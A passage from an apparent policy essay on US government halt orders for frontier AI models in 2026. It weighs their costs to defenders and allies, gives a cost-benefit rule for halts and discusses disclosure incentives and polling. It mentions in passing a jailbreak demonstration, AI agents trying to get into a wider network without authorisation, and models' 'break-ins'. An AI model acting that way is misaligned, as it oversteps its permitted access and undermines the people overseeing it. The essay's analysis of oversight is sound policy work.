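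But the letter's signatories also agreed with Anthropic that other available models could do the same work. If so, defenders had good substitutes during the suspension. Zack Korman, who co-founded a security start-up, said the letter's claims "contradict each other" and that most defenders couldn't use Mythos anyway.

Korman's criticism is fair for Fable. Mythos was a bigger loss for the organisations that had it, because the public models were a weaker substitute. In the spring, about 50 of them had used an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. Since the order left older models online, these organisations could presumably keep using Mythos Preview. The suspension probably slowed their work for a few weeks but didn't stop it.

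### Hugging Face and GLM-5.2

Hugging Face had a more serious problem in July, even though no halt order was in force: commercial frontier models' safety filters blocked its staff from analysing an attack. The staff had recorded more than 17,000 actions by the attackers and wanted AI to work out what had happened. They tried the commercial models first, which meant sending them the attackers' real commands and malicious code. The filters blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker.

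The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers. It helped them reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days, and the logs, which contained stolen passwords, never left the company. Hugging Face now advises other companies to choose and check a model they can run themselves before an attack.

Sherman (2026) argues in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a US ban on Chinese models would have removed this defence. He accepts that these models could contain backdoors, hidden flaws an attacker could exploit later, but says officials shouldn't judge a model's security value only by its country of origin.

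The case shows that a blanket ban would have a downside, but not that Hugging Face needed a Chinese model in particular. The model was useful because it was capable, had no outside provider's filters and could run on the company's own machines. An American open-weight model of similar quality might have worked as well. A hosted American model might also have worked if its provider had been willing to loosen the filters for a verified victim.

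OpenAI and Anthropic proposed something close to that last idea in an August open letter. They said frontier developers should give defenders their most capable models for responding to major cyberattacks, along with money and training, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). For this to help in an emergency, developers would have to verify hospitals, utilities and companies like Hugging Face in advance.

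The July attack also points to a risk in milder halt orders. An order to tighten a developer's filters can shut the victim of an attack out of the system as completely as a shutdown would, so any such order should exempt verified defenders.

Nobody can switch off open-weight models, which makes them a good backup but also a problem for regulators. Requiring licences only for the most dangerous ones would leave defenders free to keep the rest.

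### Countries that depend on American models

The June order cut off allies along with everyone else. The British government asked the White House for an exemption and learned there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Anthropic had been discussing access to Mythos with the EU's cybersecurity agency, so the EU had to raise the matter with Washington.

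European politicians reacted with alarm. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that AI had become as essential as electricity, and that others can unplug the infrastructure they control (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). A spokesman for the European Commission said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" (The Decoder, *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was calmer, saying that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be wrong not to learn from the shutdown and diversify.

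Hosting American models in European data centres would not protect access to them. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) warns that hosting them in France might strengthen the country's negotiating position but wouldn't prevent a cut-off. AWS's notice supports this, since AWS revoked access in every region at once.

Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to develop and run capable models of its own, but Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete with models like Mythos. He would instead secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. The threats matter because Europe would need a commitment from Washington, since Anthropic could not have kept a promise to a European customer once the US government had forbidden it to.

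Sandra Wachter, also at Oxford, suggests that Europe take the cheaper course of building smaller, more efficient models and cooperating with like-minded countries. These models could keep ordinary services running during a halt, which is what most hospitals and offices need, though they would not replace Mythos for finding software flaws.

Building frontier models would be slow and expensive. Nolan reports that the EU depends on foreign suppliers for more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing. Nine days before the June order, the Commission published plans for about €422 billion of investment over a decade in chips, data centres and software, but it had not settled where all the money would come from.

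The US government also restored access for allies later than for Americans. The organisations that regained Mythos 5 on June 26 were American, and on June 30 Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for its international partners. Officials never published a reason for keeping Mythos from allied cyber agencies. A better process would warn allied governments before a halt or immediately afterwards, and restore access for their hospitals and cyber defenders at the same stage as for American ones.

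Otherwise, American halt orders will gradually become less effective. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that unilateral control might give Washington more leverage now but encourage allies to rely less on American AI later. They might turn to Chinese, European or open-weight models, which the Commerce Department could not switch off by sending a letter to an American company.

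## When do the benefits of a halt outweigh its costs?

The June order had downsides for programmers, security teams and allied governments, and nobody has shown that it prevented an attack. That alone doesn't make it a mistake, because a halt can be worth ordering even if the harm it guards against would probably never have happened.

A simple rule is to halt a model when p × H × r is greater than C:

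- p is the chance that the model will cause serious harm if it keeps running
- H is the size of that harm
- r is the share of the harm that a halt would prevent
- C is the cost of halting

The value of r depends mainly on how many copies the order reaches, and partly on whether people can get the same ability from another model. C includes users' losses and the developer's lost sales. Those lost sales are much larger for a model already on the market than in a voluntary pause before release. If customers move to a rival, the rival gains some of those sales, so officials shouldn't count all of them as a loss to society.

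### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative, not estimates of what happened in June. Suppose a halt costs $50 million a day for 18 days, so C is $900 million. Suppose also that the harm would cost $100 billion and a halt would prevent half of it, so r is 0.5. If the harm were otherwise certain, the halt would save $50 billion. It is therefore worth ordering when p, the probability of the harm without a halt, is above $900 million divided by $50 billion, or 1.8%.

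If copies running elsewhere reduce r to 0.1, the threshold rises to 9%, and if they reduce r to 0.01, it rises to 90%. This matters for the June dispute because Anthropic said that even one of its weaker models could reproduce the Amazon demonstration. If so, switching off Fable would have prevented almost none of the harm from that technique, however dangerous it was. The two sides argued about how serious the jailbreak was, but they also needed to ask how much harm a halt would prevent.

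The same figures can be used to decide when to end the halt. Each day offline costs $50 million, so another day of the halt is worthwhile only if the model would have more than a 0.1% chance of causing the disaster if it ran that day. Once a repair brings the risk below that level, officials should lift the order.

The size of the harm matters just as much. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow an emergency order after $100 million in economic damage. If the harm still to come were also $100 million, a halt that prevented half of it would save $50 million, which would cover the cost of only one day offline. Officials should find a cheaper way to deal with harms of that size.

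### A partial restriction

Suppose officials instead make the developer send security-related requests to a weaker model, which costs $5 million a day, or $90 million over 18 days. If this measure prevents 40% of the harm, it is worth doing when p is above about 0.2%.

A full halt would cost $810 million more than this restriction and prevent only another 10% of the harm, so it is the better choice only when p is above 8.1%. When p is between 0.2% and 8.1%, officials should restrict the model and leave it running. If they compared a full halt only with doing nothing, they would switch the model off whenever p was above 1.8%.

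This depends on the restriction working. If it prevents only 10% of the harm, a full halt becomes the better choice at about 2%. Officials should therefore test a filter before relying on it, and a full halt may be justified during the few days of testing.

### When the harm is extinction

The rule gives poor guidance when H is human extinction. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that value, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of about $100 quadrillion, and the 18-day halt in the example would be worth ordering if p were above about one in 60 million. Nobody can estimate p that precisely. Anyone who thinks extinction is even remotely possible would have to support halting every frontier model, however harmless it seemed.

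Experts disagree about p far too much for the rule to work. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. According to an opinion piece in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, the median estimate among researchers in a survey published in September was a 10% chance of extinction or a similar loss of control. Other researchers consider the danger negligible.

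Even if everyone accepted the 10% estimate, it would be wrong to use it as p, because it covers all the AI that people might build over many years, whereas p is the chance of harm from one model in the next few weeks. Hubinger says the risk from present models is low. Halting one of today's models for 18 days would also do very little about a danger that comes from models nobody has built yet, so r would be tiny too.

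An opponent of the halt can use the same enormous H, because a halt might give a more careless developer the lead and so slightly raise the chance of extinction. The rule would then favour whichever side made the slightly larger guess. Fear of extinction is a reason to regulate how fast developers build more powerful models, but an official deciding whether to switch off a particular model needs evidence about what that model has done or can do.

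### Would companies hide their failures?

The rule treats p as fixed, but the threat of a halt can change it. A developer that could lose hundreds of millions of dollars has a strong reason to prevent failures, but an equally strong reason to keep quiet about any that occur, especially on its own servers.

Aviation has dealt with this problem for decades. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake and told their airline, which warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots didn't want to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. So NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. It removes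 names before sharing what it learns, and the FAA normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days, unless they involve a crime or an accident. NASA now gets roughly 100,000 reports a year.

Denmark offers a clearer before-and-after comparison. In 2001 it promised air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment if they reported incidents, and made it an offence not to report them. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Some of the increase came from a broader definition of what to report, and more reports don't prove that flying became safer. But the figures suggest that controllers had previously left many incidents unreported.

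Some people don't report incidents because they are afraid, but others don't realise they should. In 2012 inspectors at the US health department found that hospitals' incident reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. In most of the missing cases, staff hadn't thought they should report the event. OpenAI had a similar problem in May and June, when staff saw what its agents were doing and misjudged it. Protection from punishment would not have helped much there, but a precise list of reportable events, such as any unauthorised internet access by an agent, might have.

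An AI developer would be reporting a fault in a product it sells, unlike pilots and nurses, who report their own mistakes. Guidant, a maker of heart devices, is a more worrying precedent. In 2002 it corrected a flaw that could make one model of its implanted defibrillators short-circuit. Despite a duty to report and the threat of a recall, it kept selling units it had already made and did not tell doctors about the flaw. The flaw became public in 2005, after a 21-year-old patient died. Guidant later pleaded guilty to criminal charges over its reports to the Food and Drug Administration and paid $296 million.

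Fines alone would have to be huge to stop developers from hiding safety failures. Suppose a halt would cost a developer $500 million, and it has a one in ten chance of being caught if it hides the failure. The penalty for hiding would have to be about $4.5 billion, on top of the cost of the halt, before disclosure became cheaper on average. At the Kill Switch Act's ordinary maximum of $2 million a day, a fine would take more than six years to reach that sum. Raising the chance of being caught, by placing inspectors inside the company and protecting employees who speak up, would be easier. Burg and Jekielek reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that developers will volunteer serious safety findings, and the Guidant case suggests he is right.

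The evidence from 2026 on whether halts discourage companies from disclosing safety failures is mixed. Anthropic disclosed its models' three break-ins on July 30, a month after the government had let its newest models back online, so the earlier halt did not keep it from reporting them. But OpenAI had just disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic may have expected its own incidents to come out anyway. OpenAI failed to file a required report about its agents' activity on RubyGems, even though it had never faced a halt order.

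A good law would treat honest developers very differently from dishonest ones. A developer that promptly reports a failure and has contained it should not face a halt for that failure alone. But officials should still be able to stop a model that remains dangerous, no matter who reported the failure.

### Would a halt hand the lead to China?

President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Jay Clayton, who chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force, told CNBC on September 30 that letting other countries develop the technology while the United States backs away would not be sound strategy. He added that existing consumer protection and product liability laws can deal with the harms, as Asianet Newsable reported.

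The size of the American lead in AI limits how much the United States could lose from a halt. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. This estimate covers many abilities together, and the gap may be smaller for some, such as finding software flaws.

An 18-day halt is less than a tenth of the seven-month lead, and it would shorten that lead by even less because the developer can usually keep training its next model and its American rivals don't stop. The argument about China is therefore a weak objection to halting one model for a few weeks. The Trump administration evidently didn't find it decisive in June, when its Commerce Department took two of the country's best models offline.

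The argument against a halt is much stronger when the halt covers the whole industry for a long time. If every American developer stopped for about 20 months, as long as the 737 MAX was grounded, and China kept going at the same speed, the halt would last almost three times as long as China needs to close the average American lead.

But China might also slow down during an American pause. Kokotajlo says much of its progress comes from being "pulled along by ours". Chinese developers can read American research, see which methods succeed and train on American models' answers. If half of China's progress depended on America's, a six-month American pause would shorten the lead by about three months instead of six. No one has measured the share, and it would probably fall during a pause, because Chinese developers would gradually run out of American work to copy. They also have capable researchers,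 who might use the time to take the lead. So Kokotajlo's reply weakens the case against a long pause but doesn't refute it.

The case for a halt is stronger when it covers a single hosted model, since rivals can't train on the answers of a model that is offline. A halt might also protect America's lead if a developer's security is so poor that spies could steal the weights. Losing the weights of the best American model would hurt the country's position more than keeping the model off the market for a month.

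Aviation is a weak precedent for Clayton's approach, though he cites it as a case where the country promoted an industry and safety at the same time. In 1996, after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people, Congress removed the promotion of aviation from the FAA's mission because critics thought it conflicted with safety. The FAA can also ground an American aircraft even when a foreign rival might sell more planes as a result.

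### Does waiting for certainty make action too late?

Officials who wait until they are sure a model is dangerous may not act until it has already caused a disaster. Halting a model after every alarm, though, will interrupt a lot of useful work unnecessarily, and people may stop taking officials' warnings seriously.

In 1976, after a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu, the United States government feared a pandemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine caused Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, in roughly one in 100,000 recipients. Acting early was defensible given what officials knew at first. Their bigger mistake was committing to the whole programme at once, when they could have made the vaccine and waited to see whether the virus spread before giving it to people.

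An AI regulator can avoid that mistake by ordering a short halt while it checks the evidence. In the worked example, three days offline cost $150 million. Suppose that only one alarm in 100 is real. Responding to all 100 alarms with 18-day halts would cost $90 billion and prevent $50 billion of harm. Halting each model for three days, and extending only the one halt that proves necessary, would prevent the same harm for about $16 billion. So a regulator that can test models quickly can justify acting on much weaker evidence. This assumes that the tests are reliable, which is hard to ensure in three days.

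The Cato Institute argues that a company's internal warning should not be enough to trigger a state governor's emergency powers over AI without independent scrutiny. That standard is sensible for an order that lasts weeks, but in the first hours of an escape, the company's own logs may be the only evidence. The article says its reforms would not stop a governor from responding in those hours, though it is hard to see how a governor could use the powers before anyone independent had examined the evidence. A better rule would let an internal warning justify a halt of a few days and require an independent finding for anything longer.

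The most useful early action in June would have been the even milder step of stopping one test. When OpenAI's responders confirmed on June 27 that agents were trying to get into the wider network, stopping the test would have caused almost no disruption, since no customer depended on it. Even a small suspicion is enough to justify a halt that disrupts so little.

### What the public wants

Most Americans want more control over AI. In late September, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, surveyed 2,140 adults from a panel recruited by random sampling. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, but this doesn't show which powers they would give the government to do so.

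The best poll on specific powers is Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which questioned 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19, while Fable and Mythos were offline. It found that 81% would let the federal government stop a company from releasing an AI system that "is found to pose a risk". This wording is easy to support because it leaves open who would make the finding and how large the risk would have to be. The published results also include no "don't know" answer. Blocking a release is also different from withdrawing a model that people already use.

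Support was lower when Verasight asked who should generally have the final say in safety disputes. Forty-nine percent chose the government, 15% chose AI companies and 35% were unsure. Verasight also asked whom people trusted more to judge whether Anthropic's model was safe, a week into the first federal shutdown of an AI model. Thirty percent chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, while 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation.

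Representative Lieu's office cites 86% support for a shutdown capability, which matches a result in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels on June 10 and 11, and 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. The question didn't cover how the switch would work or who would control it. People tend to agree with poll statements, so the figure probably overstates support a little.

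The same survey shows how much support for a pause depends on the alternative. When the choice was between no regulation and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, 63% chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21% did. That should make us cautious about three polls from September:

- Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar bill, and 68% supported it, according to Common Dreams. The question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so it can't show how many people want only one of them.
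- Reuters and Ipsos asked 1,277 adults online whether slowing AI development would be good or bad. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 55% said good and 13% bad.
- Politico and Public First asked 2,064 adults online to choose between pausing development and continuing it, and 48% chose a pause and 31% chose to continue, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The pause option said that AI was already advanced enough, as the Ukrainian site Irtafax paraphrases it.

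None of these three offered mandatory standards as an alternative, and many of the people who chose a pause might have preferred them.

Answers about China also depend on the question. In the Reuters poll, 73% said developing AI safely was more important, and 23% said staying ahead of the rest of the world was. Yet CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults in the same week, reports that most Americans think the country must develop AI faster than China. People can hold both views, but a politician could quote either poll and ignore the other.

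Voters may also care less than these numbers suggest. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters just before the June order, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The summer's break-ins may have changed that.

Support for public ownership is high. Verasight told half its respondents that Senator Sanders had proposed making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund, and 64% supported the idea. Among the other half, who were told only that "a Senator" had proposed it, 69% supported it. But owning shares through a fund is very different from having officials run a model. None of these polls measured support for a military takeover of a dangerous system, for letting officials shut one down before a hearing, or for a halt that would switch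 off a model respondents used at work.
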